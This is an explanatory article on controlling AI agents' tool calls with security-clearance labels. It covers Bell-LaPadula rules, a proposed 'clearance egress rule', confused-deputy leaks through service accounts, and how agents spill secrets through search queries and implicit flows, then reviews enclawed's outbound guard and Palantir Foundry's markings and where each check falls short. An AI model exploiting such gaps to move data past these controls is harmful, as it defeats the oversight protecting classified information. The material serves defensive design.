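# Checking AI agents' tool calls against the user's security clearance, and detecting information spills

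## Clearances, tool calls and spills

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, querying a database, sending a message or editing a file. Each action is a tool call, and the service, database or address it reaches is the call's endpoint. Many people who use agents in governments, and in companies that handle government secrets, hold a security clearance, which determines what they may read. An agent working for such a person can break secrecy by fetching material the person isn't allowed to see, or by sending material the person is allowed to see to a place that isn't authorized to hold it.

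Software can check each call for both faults before running it. A "clearance egress rule", which is not a standard term, allows a call only if the user is cleared for the endpoint and the endpoint is cleared for the data sent. ("Egress" is the security term for data leaving a system.) Both conditions, and most of the vocabulary, come from US military computing in the 1970s.

### Levels, compartments and need to know

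The United States sorts classified information into three levels by the harm that disclosure would do to national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Everything below Confidential is Unclassified. If the levels are numbered from 0 for Unclassified to 3 for Top Secret, someone cleared to level 2 (Secret) may handle material at levels 0, 1 and 2.

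To read a file, a person needs both a high enough clearance and a "need to know", which means a reason to see the file as part of their duties. US military pilots all hold at least a Secret clearance, but they may open only the documents that bear on their orders. Agencies formalise part of this requirement through compartments, which are named categories that each need separate permission and often have a code word. A Top Secret holder cannot open a Secret document in a compartment if they lack permission for that compartment. The rest of need to know requires a judgement about the person and the task, which cannot be made by comparing labels.

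A label, then, is a pair: a level n and a set of compartments K. Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties*, give the standard way to compare two of them:

(n₁, K₁) dominates (n₂, K₂) exactly when n₁ ≥ n₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂.

Both conditions have to hold, so for some pairs of labels, neither dominates the other. For example, if ORCA is an invented compartment, Top Secret without ORCA does not dominate Secret with ORCA because it lacks the compartment. Secret with ORCA does not dominate Top Secret without ORCA either, because its level is lower.

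Derived material needs a label too. If someone writes a summary from two documents, the summary gets their join, the lowest label that dominates both:

(n₁, K₁) ⊕ (n₂, K₂) = (max(n₁, n₂), K₁ ∪ K₂).

In an example from Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, joining Top Secret with compartment A to Secret with compartment B gives Top Secret with both A and B. The idea goes back to Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), in which the join depends only on the labels of the inputs, not on what the program does with them. A sum, a translation and a one-line summary of the same two files therefore all get the same label. This makes the join easy to compute, but the result can be too low. The join of any number of Secret labels is Secret, yet officials sometimes rule that a collection of Secret facts, such as all the technical capabilities of one weapon, is Top Secret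 once it is in a single document.

### No reading up, no writing down

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out the first results of the model that now carries their names, in a technical report for the research corporation MITRE. Later writers have restated it many times. In Sandhu's version, with λ for "the label of", a running program s that acts for some user faces two rules:

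- It may read an object o only if λ(s) dominates λ(o).
- It may write to an object o only if λ(o) dominates λ(s).

People usually call these "no read up" and "no write down". The first extends to computers a rule that guards and filing clerks had always enforced. Nobody applies the second, known as the star property, to people. An officer who has read Secret files may still write an Unclassified memo, and her superiors trust her to keep the secrets out of it. Cristiá and Rossi explain that computers need the stricter rule because an operating system can monitor which files a program opens but cannot track what the program does with their contents in memory. A program that has a Secret file open for reading and an Unclassified file open for writing can copy the Secret contents into the Unclassified file undetected.

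In an example from Sandhu, Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Harry gives Dick a text editor that works well but, without Dick's knowledge, copies the file to a place where Harry can read it. If Tom and Dick are Secret users and Harry is an Unclassified one, the star property prevents this leak, because an editor running at Secret can write its copy only at Secret or above, where Harry can't read it. Sandhu concludes that the system should assume the worst about programs and treat information as having flowed wherever it could flow from something read to something written. A Secret user who wants to write an Unclassified document has to log in again at the Unclassified level and use a program that cannot read anything secret.

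Denning allowed a program's label to come from either the clearance of the user who owns it or the history of what it has read. Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, use both. They give each user a clearance and a current level, which can be lower than the clearance. A single condition then lets a user both read and write an object if its label lies between the user's current level and clearance. Replacing the current level with what an agent has read so far gives very nearly the clearance egress rule.

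### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model can't run a developer's code, so every tool call is a round trip. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle for its coding agent. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the software around the model runs it, appends the output to the original prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer to the user.

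Tool dispatch is the step at which that software decides whether to run a requested call. It is the natural place for a check because the request is complete, with the endpoint and every argument written out, and nothing has yet left the machine. The check can also compare labels in ordinary code, so the model cannot use persuasion to get past it.

The model's context is everything it has read so far in the task: the user's request, the documents and the results of earlier calls. The context label is the join of the labels of all these items. It starts as the label of the user's request and can only rise as the task goes on.

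A check at dispatch misses server tool calls and the context sent to the model. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic notes that a server tool has usually already run by the time the application sees the call. A customer who wants to check such calls against a clearance must therefore switch the tool off and supply a client tool instead. Each turn of the loop also sends the context to wherever the model runs, so if the model runs in a provider's data centre, the provider receives every document the agent has read. The model's host therefore needs a label that dominates the context label on every turn, whether or not the agent calls a tool.

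### The two tests

Write U for the user's label, E for the endpoint's and D for the label of the data in the call, with ≥ for "dominates". The clearance egress rule allows a call only if it passes both of these:

- Read test: U ≥ E. The user is cleared for what the endpoint holds.
- Send test: E ≥ D. The endpoint is cleared for what the call carries.

U and E come from a register that somebody maintains. D is harder. The arguments of a call may be six words long, but a model chose those words after reading everything in its context, and nothing in the words records which document shaped them. So the safe course is Sandhu's worst case, which sets D equal to the context label C. For an endpoint with a single label, covering both what it holds and what it may receive, the two tests then collapse into one line:

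U ≥ E ≥ C.

After the call runs, its result enters the context and the software updates the label to C ⊕ E.

It follows that if the task begins with material the user may read (U ≥ C), the context never rises above her clearance, and she may always read the agent's final answer. Any call that runs has U ≥ E, so the user's label dominates both C and E. The join is the *lowest* label that dominates both, so the user's label dominates the join as well. This assumes correct labels. If an administrator discovers halfway through that one document should have been Top Secret and corrects its label, C may jump above U. No endpoint can then satisfy the chain, and every further call fails, which is about what one would want.

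Bell and LaPadula's model lets a low program write to a high file it cannot read. The read test forbids this, so a Secret user's agent cannot post to a Top Secret mailbox. Little is lost, because most tool calls send something back, if only an error message, and Sandhu mentions that some systems ban writing up anyway because a low program could damage high data. An organisation that needs a drop box can give the endpoint two labels, one for what it returns and one for what it may receive, and run each test against the matching label.

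### Why a search query is a transfer

In Bell and LaPadula's terms, a web search is a write followed by a read, because the agent sends out a query before it gets results back. Suppose an agent learns from a Secret database that a ship needs a particular pump at a particular port by Friday, and it searches for suppliers who can deliver that pump there by then. The part, the place and the date are now in a search company's logs. Denning listed "parameter passing, and message sending" among the operations that move information from one object to another, and a search does both.

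Scanning the query for secret words would catch the pump but miss what Denning called implicit flow. Her example is a program that sets b to 0 only if a equals 0. If b was not 0 beforehand, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. An agent leaks information in the same way if it looks up tomorrow's weather in a port only when the database shows a shipment due there. The words "weather tomorrow" and the name of a town are harmless in themselves, but they reveal sensitive information when the search comes from a defence ministry. Setting D to the context label prevents this because the label rose when the agent read the database, regardless of what the query contains. The send test then stops the search in either case, so the search company sees nothing.

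### An analyst and three endpoints

An analyst is cleared Secret with compartment ORCA, so her label is (2, {ORCA}). Her agent reaches its tools through a service account, a login that belongs to the software rather than a person. This account is cleared Top Secret with ORCA, so its label is (3, {ORCA}). Three endpoints are available: a public web search labeled (0, ∅), an ORCA logistics database labeled (2, {ORCA}), and a registry of intelligence sources labeled (3, ∅), which means Top Secret with no compartment. The analyst's first request is Unclassified. The last column shows the outcome if the software mistakenly runs the read test on the service account.

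| Context label | Endpoint | Read test (analyst) | Send test | Outcome | Outcome with the service account's clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, ∅), before the agent reads the database | Web search (0, ∅) | pass | pass | runs | runs |
| (0, ∅) | Logistics database (2, {ORCA}) | pass | pass | runs | runs |
| (0, ∅) | Source registry (3, ∅) | fail: 2 < 3 | pass | blocked | **runs** |
| (2, {ORCA}), after the agent reads the database | Web search (0, ∅) | pass | fail: 0 < 2, no ORCA | blocked | blocked |
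| (2, {ORCA}) | Logistics database (2, {ORCA}) | pass | pass | runs | runs |
| (2, {ORCA}) | Source registry (3, ∅) | fail: 2 < 3 | fail: no ORCA | blocked | blocked |

The web search gets a different answer in the two halves of the table only because the context has changed. The analyst, the search engine and the tool are the same, so a list of approved tools would give the same answer both times. At the start of the task, the chain U ≥ E ≥ C allows endpoints with any of six labels (levels 0, 1 and 2, each with or without ORCA). After one read of the logistics database, C equals U, so only endpoints labelled exactly Secret ORCA are allowed.

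The call in the registry's last row is unsafe because it would show ORCA material to the people who run the registry, who have no permission for ORCA. This is true even though the material is Secret and the registry is Top Secret, which is a higher level.

The analyst should have her agent do its web searches before it opens the database. If she needs the web again, she can start a new task with an empty context, the modern equivalent of logging in again at a lower level. She must not paste ORCA details into the new request, and the scheme relies on her to comply, as it relied on people in 1973. Because the scheme assumes the worst case, an agent that has read even one unimportant row of the database loses web access for the rest of the task. Finer label tracking, as in Microsoft's research system FIDES, is meant to restore some of that access.

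### Whose clearance counts

The bold entry in the table is a leak. The service account is allowed to open the registry but the analyst is not, and the agent gives her whatever it finds there. She could cause this unintentionally. She might ask who first reported a delay at the port, and the model might reasonably search the registry for the answer.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that is tricked or misdirected into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could tell the compiler which file to write its debugging output to. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write files there, but the same directory held the company's billing records.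 One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output to it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence to write in that directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not indicate which one it was opening a given file for. He found the obvious patches hopeless. Forbidding the billing file's name leaves other sensitive files exposed, and forbidding the whole directory blocks legitimate requests. The last time he wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen logical operators. He proposed using capabilities instead. A capability is a single reference that both names a file and carries the authority to use it. The user would supply a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not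 have a capability for it.

An agent with a service account has a worse version of the compiler's problem because it chooses its own endpoints. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. It advises against long-lived or shared credentials. Instead, when a person starts a task, the system should issue a token bound to that person and to the agent's runtime. The agent then exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and one action. This is close in spirit to Hardy's remedy. If the analyst's agent calls the registry with a credential derived from her clearance, the registry's access check will reject the call even if the check at dispatch has failed. The service account's clearance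 still limits what the agent can reach, but it should never be used in place of U.

But per-user credentials don't help with the send test. The analyst is allowed to search the web, so her token for the search tool is valid whatever the query contains. OpenAI says that combining access to sensitive data with a tool that sends data outside creates a path for disclosure, so it recommends reviewing tools in combination.

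An agent sometimes replies to several people at once, for example in a team chat. In Denning's model, information may flow to a group only if it may flow to the highest label that every member dominates. That label has the lowest of the members' levels and only the compartments they all share. If the analyst shares a channel with a colleague who is cleared Top Secret but lacks the ORCA compartment, U for the channel is (2, ∅). An agent replying there may not read the logistics database, even though the analyst could read it alone and her colleague has a higher clearance level.

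### Spills and system high

A spill occurs when a check fails or does not exist and information ends up where it should not be. *SP 800-53*, the catalogue of security controls for federal systems from the US standards agency NIST, defines information spillage as the arrival of information on systems "not authorized to process" it. NIST's glossary entry for *spillage* reproduces definitions from 2015 that cover a move to a lower level or to a "different security category", which fits the ORCA material in the Top Secret registry. A later wording, under NIST's *contamination*, adds Controlled Unclassified Information, the government's term for material that is not secret but has restrictions on who may receive it.

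These definitions concern systems, but a supplementary control in NIST's catalogue covers staff exposed to information outside their access authorisations. It makes sense to define a spill as putting information on a system, or in front of a person, not authorised to hold it, because an agent can cause either one. If a call that should have failed the send test goes through, it puts data on an unauthorised system. Wrongly allowing a call that should have failed the read test brings data into the agent's context, and the agent can then include it in an answer to someone who isn't authorised to see it.

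According to NIST, a spill typically occurs when someone transmits information believed to be at one level and later finds out that the level was higher. This is a problem for any rule based on labels, and both tests would have passed at the time of the transfer. The clearance egress rule enforces the labels it has, so it lets through a document that is labeled too low.

One old way to avoid mistakes in labelling individual items is "system high" operation, which treats everything on a network as having the highest classification level of anything on it. An Unclassified lunch menu on a Secret system-high network is handled as Secret until a person reviews and releases it. This limits who may log on, because under the definition in NIST's *system high mode*, every user needs a clearance and formal approval for all the information on the system, but a need to know for only some of it. The term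 is dated, and the 2015 glossary had already marked it for deletion.

The clearance egress rule never blocks a call that stays inside such a network. If the network's single label is H, every endpoint and everything an agent reads has label H, and every user's label dominates H, so U ≥ E ≥ C holds for all such calls. An agent can therefore fetch a personnel file or a war plan for a user who has no need to see it, and the call will pass the label check. The send test matters only at the edge, where it blocks every call to a lower system, even if the information sent is not sensitive. If a single Top Secret document arrives on a Secret network, it is no longer true that every user is cleared for everything there. Either the network becomes Top Secret and most of its users lose their access, or somebody has to find and remove every copy.

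## enclawed: a gateway with a built-in classification ladder

enclawed is agent software with Bell and LaPadula's levels and compartments built in. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes how he made it by copying the open-source assistant OpenClaw and hardening the copy for hospitals, banks, defence contractors and government networks. He compared it with eleven other projects, from chat front ends to prompt scanners, and found a classification lattice in none of them. Its code includes a function that decides whether a person with one label may read an object with another, so it looks like a ready-made clearance egress rule. But the part of enclawed that stops outgoing traffic compares addresses and never looks at a label.

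### From OpenClaw to enclawed

A gateway is a program that connects a person's chat apps to language models and tools. By Metere's count, OpenClaw comes with more than 24 chat platforms and more than 40 cloud model providers, and each works as soon as the user enters credentials for it. Anyone can publish an extension that adds a channel, model or tool, and OpenClaw loads it without verifying a signature. According to OpenClaw's documentation, this kind of assistant holds credentials, reads mail and runs commands on real computers. In a comparison with a rival agent, OpenClaw's developers say that sandboxing, which would confine those commands, is off by default.

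Metere thinks this is the right design for a hobbyist, but he argues that a regulated organisation can't fix it by changing settings. An upgrade or a new extension can switch a forbidden service back on, and an extension meant to police the others would load through the same unverified path. He therefore put his checks in code that runs before any extension. At first he also deleted 78 extensions for cloud services, because he wanted unsafe options to be unreachable, not just switched off. He later restored them and made loading depend on a signature. In the current version, 28 extensions have a signed manifest, a file that declares what the extension is and what it needs. Another 96, mainly for cloud services, have none, and the strict version of enclawed does not load them.

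Metere also predicted that OpenClaw would never adopt such constraints, because they would break the product its users rely on. On 29 September, *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) announced an OpenClaw platform for managing agents in "sensitive environments", and said that IT departments in most organisations ban software like OpenClaw. The platform has not reached version 1.0. The announcement weakens Metere's prediction, though he did say that regulated users would need something like a separate product.

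### Levels instead of roles or attributes

Much company software uses role-based access control, which gives permissions to roles such as nurse or accountant. Attribute-based access control is more flexible because its rules can test almost any property of the user, the data or the situation.

Metere wanted a model that puts preventing disclosure first, that users and extensions cannot switch off, and that different industries can share. He rejected roles as the main mechanism because a role determines which resources a group may open but does not account for how sensitive the data is. A nurse's role might let her agent open a patient's record and also send email, but the role does not link these two permissions. Attribute rules could link them, but Metere considers such rules harder to verify formally and expects them to drift over time. He also rejected the very general access matrix of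 Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman. No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules in that model, whether a right will ever reach someone who should not have it.

Bell and LaPadula's comparison needs only two integers and two sets, and it gives a definite answer for every pair of labels, which makes the code easy to check. However, a ladder cannot express conditions such as "only during a shift" or "only the doctor's own patients". Metere leaves these to roles and attributes, which can determine who receives which compartments and release markings.

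### The label

An enclawed label has a level n and a set of compartments K, as before, plus a set R of releasability caveats. A caveat restricts who may receive material, whatever their clearance. However, Metere's dominance test compares only the levels and compartments.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026), a later paper on the same project, lists NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") among the caveats. A British officer at a US command who holds a Secret clearance with the right compartments would pass the dominance test for a Secret NOFORN file, even though the marking is meant to keep foreign nationals from seeing it. An organisation that relies on these markings would have to check them separately.

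The rule for derived material does include caveats. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026), a paper about the instruction packages that agents load, combines levels and compartments with the usual join and intersects the caveats, R₁ ∩ R₂.

Intersection works if R lists permitted recipients. If one file may go to Americans and Britons and another to Americans and Australians, a summary of both may go only to Americans. But intersection fails if R lists prohibitions. Taken literally, the formula would drop the NOFORN marking from a summary of a NOFORN file and an unmarked file, because the two files' sets have nothing in common.

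### Ladders for different industries

enclawed has five built-in ladders, and an organisation can write its own in a short file. The software accepts a custom ladder if its ranks run from 0 without gaps and no two levels share a name. The built-in ladders for government, health care and finance are as follows.

| Rank | Government | Health care | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unclassified | Public | Public |
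| 1 | Controlled Unclassified Information | Internal | Internal |
| 2 | Confidential | Protected health information | Confidential |
| 3 | Secret | Sensitive protected health information | Material non-public information |
| 4 | Top Secret | Embargoed research | Privileged counsel |
| 5 | Top Secret//SCI | | |

Secret has rank 3 here, not 2, because Controlled Unclassified Information has its own rank. Two systems that exchange labels should therefore compare level names rather than rank numbers.

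A ladder also ranks unrelated kinds of secrets against each other. In the health ladder, embargoed research outranks sensitive patient records, so a scientist cleared for unpublished trial results could read patients' psychiatric notes. In the finance ladder, a lawyer cleared for privileged advice could read about every unannounced merger at the bank. Compartments prevent this if somebody assigns them. Metere's examples include MENTAL-HEALTH, GENETICS and M_AND_A. If a psychiatric note is in the MENTAL-HEALTH compartment, a scientist without that compartment can't read it, whatever her level.

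The top government rung, Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), has a similar problem. SCI consists of many separate compartments, but the ladder treats it as one more level. The full dominance test still checks the individual compartments, which a comparison of ranks alone ignores.

### Warnings and refusals

enclawed comes in two versions, which Metere calls flavors. The operator chooses one through a setting that the program reads at startup and cannot change until it restarts. Both run the same code. The "open" version, which is the default, is meant to stay compatible with OpenClaw. It loads an unsigned extension with a warning and does not enforce the lists of permitted channels, model providers and hosts. The "enclaved" version rejects the extension and enforces the lists. It also locks the set of trusted signing keys after startup, so that nothing the agent reads later can lead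 it to trust a new signer.

With its default settings, enclawed therefore provides labels, logs and warnings but does not block outgoing data. This may help users find out what a strict policy would break, but it does not prevent a spill, because the data has already left by the time anyone reads the warning.

### The outbound guard

In the enclaved version, the guard replaces the standard JavaScript functions for making web requests and opening network connections with versions that check the destination first. The guard allows a connection if the destination is on the deployment's list of permitted hosts. By default, it also allows connections to address ranges that the organisation has designated for its private network. It refuses all others and records each refusal in enclawed's tamper-evident log.

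Each extension that uses the network also has a narrower list of hosts. Its manifest must state that it needs network access and name every host it will contact. The signature covers this list, so nobody can add a host without invalidating the signature. The enclaved version gives an extension network access only if its manifest records that it has passed testing.

While the extension runs, the guard restricts it to the hosts declared in its manifest. If a calendar extension declares only a calendar server and then tries to reach a mail server, the guard records a violation, even though the deployment permits that mail server for other extensions. After the run, a separate check compares the hosts the extension declared with those it contacted. The check treats contact with an undeclared host as dangerous, but only issues advice about a declared host that went unused. Metere calls such over-declaration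 benign. It doesn't indicate that anything went wrong during the run, but a long list of unused hosts still gives a faulty extension more places to send data.

The violation record is good evidence that an extension misdescribed itself, but it doesn't show whether the data was too sensitive for its destination. If an extension sent a Top Secret paragraph to an Unclassified server it had properly declared, the declared and observed lists would match.

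### Where enclawed consults the ladder

Two of Metere's requirements closely resemble the read test and the send test. The gateway must refuse to show data above the user's tier and refuse to write data below its original classification. But when he matches enclawed's components to NIST's security controls, he assigns control of information flow to the outbound guard, which relies on host names and address ranges.

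The project's demonstration shows the two mechanisms in separate scenes, according to the read-me file reproduced on Pkg Stats' *enclawed* page. In one scene, a Secret user may read a Secret object but may not read a Top Secret one or write to a Public one. Another scene uses only a list of two permitted hosts to allow a request to the local machine and block one to OpenAI's servers.

In enclawed, the ladder mainly affects what the software loads. The table lists the checks in Metere's three papers that are relevant to a clearance egress rule.

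| What enclawed checks | When | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| An extension | At startup | The extension's level with the levels its signer may approve |
| A skill, or package of instructions | At startup | The skill's label with the operator's clearance |
| A tool server | Before first use and again at each call | The server's rank with a rank fixed in advance for that server |
| A tool on that server | At each call | The tool's name with a list of permitted names |
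| An outgoing connection | At each connection | The destination with lists of hosts and address ranges |

The rule for skills does check a person's clearance, since an operator may not load a skill labeled above their own clearance. This check runs once, before the agent has read anything. When the agent later uses the skill, a different gate compares the requested action with the skill's declared actions, such as reading a certain folder or contacting a certain host. Depending on how far someone has verified the skill, the gate may also require a person to approve an irreversible action. The gate does not compare the data's label with the destination's label.

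The check on tool servers comes nearest to the clearance egress rule, because it runs at tool dispatch and uses the ladder. It concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools on other computers. Metere objects that MCP includes no check that "a server's level dominates the level of the data" about to go there, which is exactly the send test. In his remedy, the server publishes a signed statement of its level. enclawed verifies the signature, confirms that the signer may vouch for that level and then requires

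rank of the server ≥ required rank.

The required rank comes from a register entry that somebody fills in for each server beforehand. It stays the same whatever the agent has read, even if the agent has just opened the most secret file on the network. The comparison also leaves out compartments, so a Top Secret server with no permission for ORCA would pass a check for Secret ORCA material.

In the case that prompted this work, Metere wanted his agent to use Google's Gmail server at the Internal level, but Google publishes no signed statement of the kind he proposes. For connectors that ship with it, enclawed can skip the level check and rely on the connector's own signed manifest instead. The list of permitted tools still applies, so the agent may search mail and write a draft, but enclawed refuses a request to delete everything. The list limits what the agent can do to the mailbox but doesn't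 restrict what it writes in the draft.

### From a host list to a clearance egress rule

A host list can replace the send test when every permitted host may hold everything the agent could ever read. E ≥ C then holds for every permitted call, so checking the address is enough. Metere designed enclawed for something close to this: a single enclave with local models, no connection to the public internet and one user who holds the organisation's highest tier. The enclaved version in effect runs an isolated system-high network.

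The equivalence fails once the permitted hosts have different labels. If an organisation lists both a Secret database and an Unclassified staff directory, an agent can read from the first and write to the second while connecting only to approved addresses. The analyst with the ORCA clearance has a related problem, because a host list must either allow or block the search engine for her whole task. Allowing it means ORCA details can leak in a query once her agent has read the logistics database, but blocking it also prevents the harmless searches at the start. Metere blocks it, which is safer but more restrictive.

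enclawed already has several of the parts it would need. If the software replaced the fixed rank in the tool-server check with the current context label, and used the full dominance test, it would have the send test. The function for the read test exists, but somebody has to supply the clearance of the person at the keyboard. The largest missing part is a running record of what the agent has read. Metere specifies in the skills paper that every tool input and output must carry a label and that a gate must reject anything unlabelled, which would provide the raw material for such a record. He leaves open how to lower a label safely when an output depends only on harmless inputs, and calls the join "correct but blunt".

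The software also now has a place where such a check could run. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), an October paper that extends enclawed to supercomputers, describes a gate that runs after the existing tool gate and before each command the agent executes. It includes command parsers, a budget of computing hours, and rules for remote logins and copying.

### What the 356 tests measure

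Metere reports that enclawed passes all 356 of its tests, of which 261 are unit tests of single components and 95 are adversarial tests that imitate an attacker. The paper's abstract gives an earlier total of 204. Thirteen unit tests cover the arithmetic of labels and eleven cover the ladders. The largest group, 82 tests, checks that the repository matches the paper's description, for instance that each cloud extension is blocked. The adversarial tests include forged signatures, altered logs and attempts to reach unlisted hosts.

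The tests exposed ten defects, which he fixed before publication. Two of them affected labels directly. Code could change a label's compartments after creating the label, and the program that reads labels sometimes promoted Top Secret to Top Secret//SCI by mistake. Either fault could have made a correct dominance test give the wrong answer.

The whole suite takes about one second because it tests the components without running a language model. It therefore doesn't measure a spill rate. That would require having agents carry out tasks with labelled documents and counting how often information reached the wrong place. The suite also doesn't measure how many legitimate tasks the agent can still finish under the enclaved version's restrictions. A rule that blocked every call would have a spill rate of zero but be useless, so an organisation choosing a system needs both numbers.

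Metere's later experiments are larger but measure other things. For the tool-server check, he had a small language model invent 27,025 different tool names that were not on the permitted list, and enclawed refused them all. This confirms that the list requires an exact match, but it does not test what data goes to a permitted tool. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) compares enclawed with OpenClaw on 1,600 sample messages and log entries. enclawed caught every bad one and OpenClaw caught none, but Metere had built the samples from patterns that enclawed's detectors look for. The comparison also excludes the cases in which a clearance egress rule matters most, which are paraphrased leaks and agents that read data and pass it on without changing anything.

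### One user, no identities, and the operating system

enclawed assumes a single user at the top tier, which removes half of the problem that a clearance check exists to solve. With nobody of lower clearance on the system, the read test can never fail, and a service account cannot give one user access that belongs to another. An organisation that connected enclawed to a shared chat channel would lose this protection. Metere excludes such use and says that organisations that need to identify the person making a request should connect their own login system and attach a clearance to every session. enclawed has no built-in way to do this.

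Metere also acknowledges that the outbound guard runs inside the program it protects and can't control everything else on the machine. For a classified network, he requires the operating system to restrict outgoing connections too, and to enforce the same lattice as enclawed on which programs may read which files. Moving material between networks of different levels requires separate, accredited equipment or a person who reviews each transfer. enclawed isn't certified for classified use, and Metere leaves validated encryption, secure facilities and the formal assessment to the organisation that installs it.

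## Palantir's classification markings, which travel with the data

enclawed labels software and keeps lists of permitted hosts. Foundry, a data platform from the US company Palantir, labels the data itself. Organisations use Foundry to combine data from many sources and to build applications on it. Palantir offers it for classified government data, as well as for banks and hospitals. In June 2026 the Army made Foundry part of the shared data layer for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its new battlefield network, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

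Palantir calls the labels classification markings. Foundry checks them whenever someone opens the data, in any application or tool, so an agent's query gets the same check as a person's.

### What a marking requires of a user

Foundry controls access with roles and markings. A role, such as Viewer or Owner, gives a person access to a particular resource, and any owner can make someone else an owner. A marking shuts out everyone who does not hold it, whatever their role, so a user needs both a suitable role and every marking on the resource. In an example from Palantir's *Markings*, the owner of a dataset marked as containing personal information cannot remove the marking without a separate permission, which administrators control centrally. Security engineers call roles a discretionary control and markings a mandatory one.

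Classification markings are a version for government secrets. They are off by default, and Palantir has to configure them because institutions mark their documents differently. Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls* describes how they combine. Markings belong to categories, such as the type of data or the countries that may receive it. In a conjunctive category the user needs all the markings on the file, and in a disjunctive category any one of them is enough. If M is the set of markings the user satisfies and K is the set of markings on the file from one category, the user must meet this condition for every category that appears on the file:

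- Conjunctive category: K ⊆ M.
- Disjunctive category: K ∩ M ≠ ∅.

Levels fit the same formula, because a person cleared for Top Secret also satisfies the Secret marking. Compartments would go in a conjunctive category. Palantir's example of a disjunctive category is a "release to" list with the markings GBR and CAN, for Britain and Canada. A user who belongs only to the British group can read a file that carries both markings. The access check therefore covers releasability, which enclawed's dominance test leaves out.

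### How markings follow the data

Each dataset has a file classification, which controls who can find it, and a data classification, which controls who can see its contents. Foundry computes the data classification from the file classification and the data classifications of everything upstream, and nobody can edit it directly. The computation is the join from Denning's model, so the result is at least as strict as any of the inputs. If an engineer combines a table releasable to Britain and Canada with one releasable to Britain and Australia, a reader has to satisfy both restrictions, so a Briton can read the result but a Canadian or an Australian can't.

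Someone who satisfies the file classification but not the data classification can still see the dataset's name, description and column headings. These can be revealing, for example if the name identifies an informant's employer. An organisation that wants to hide the dataset's existence has to raise the file classification too.

Datasets sit in projects, and a project can have a maximum classification. When an official raises the classification of a source table, a table derived from it in another project can end up above that project's maximum. Foundry then protects the derived table at the higher classification, displays a warning and blocks rebuilds of the table until somebody resolves the conflict.

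Unlike markings, roles do not follow the data, and neither do rules that filter a table's rows and columns. Suppose such a rule shows each officer only her own unit's records, and her agent writes a summary of them into a table that the whole brigade can open. The rule restricts which records the agent can read, but it does not apply to the summary. Palantir's *Access control propagation* lists tool calls by a language model as one of seven operations that do not carry such rules over to their output. Once the data is in the model's context, the model can summarise it and return it with "no remaining association to the source policy". Palantir advises putting a marking on the underlying data as well.

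### Whose permissions the model uses

AIP Logic is Palantir's tool for building functions that call language models. According to Palantir's *AIP Logic*, the model reads on a user's behalf and can never see data the user is not authorised to read. If the analyst from the first section asked who had first reported the delay at the port, her agent would get nothing from the Top Secret registry. The read test here uses the data's own label instead of the endpoint's, which is more precise because a single table can hold columns with different classifications.

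Agents that run without a person present need some other identity. In *Agentic Workflows in Foundry*, a set of answers to webinar questions, Palantir recommends giving them a narrowly limited service identity, and warns developers not to treat that identity as equivalent to every user's permissions. Where access depends on the individual, Palantir recommends that the agent log in as the user or act explicitly on the user's behalf. Some of Palantir's agent templates may still use a service account, so developers have to check.

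Palantir is also testing agents that receive their credentials from Foundry automatically. The developer sets the limits of those credentials when publishing the agent, according to *Scoped permissions*. These limits restrict the damage a faulty agent can do, but they do not replace a check on each user.

Palantir's documentation is less clear about whether markings carry over to the text a model writes. It recommends markings when protection has to extend to model outputs, but its worked examples of inheritance are a dataset, a column and a resource created inside a project. Foundry's logs can contain prompts and the model's replies, and Palantir's *Log permissions* warns that these logs do not inherit markings from the data the model read. An administrator has to choose the logs' markings manually, based on the most sensitive data the workflow might touch. If the administrator chooses none,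 anyone with editing rights on the workflow can read the logs once log access is turned on.

Palantir explains that the platform can't determine in advance every source a workflow may reach. It would not need to if it kept a context label and updated it after each read, as Microsoft's FIDES does.

### An earlier design for NATO levels

Özgür and Uygun wanted to apply clearances to the model as well as to the documents. In *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024), they imagined a NATO user cleared for Confidential material who gets a language model to reproduce a Secret document from its training data. Filtering the user's searches would not stop this, because the document's contents are already in the model.

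The design has two parts, which an organisation can use separately or together. The first limits retrieval, the step in which software searches a document store and adds matching passages to the prompt, to documents that the user's roles and clearance allow. The second is a mixture of experts, a model made of several neural networks and a router that chooses among them. The organisation trains a separate expert for each combination of role and level, using only the documents allowed for that combination. Four roles (human resources, accounting, IT and normal user) and five levels (NATO's four classifications plus unclassified) require 20 experts. The router chooses only among the experts that the user may consult.

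Foundry's check on reads does the same job as the retrieval filter. Özgür and Uygun's separate experts address a leak that data markings alone can't stop, but they are harder to correct. If NATO raises a document from Confidential to Secret, an administrator can change the retrieval filter immediately, but the Confidential expert has already been trained on the text and must be retrained. The design also attaches no label to the answer, so a user with Secret clearance could paste a Secret summary anywhere. Özgür and Uygun wrote that their architecture prevents leakage, but they ran no experiment.

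### At the edge of the platform

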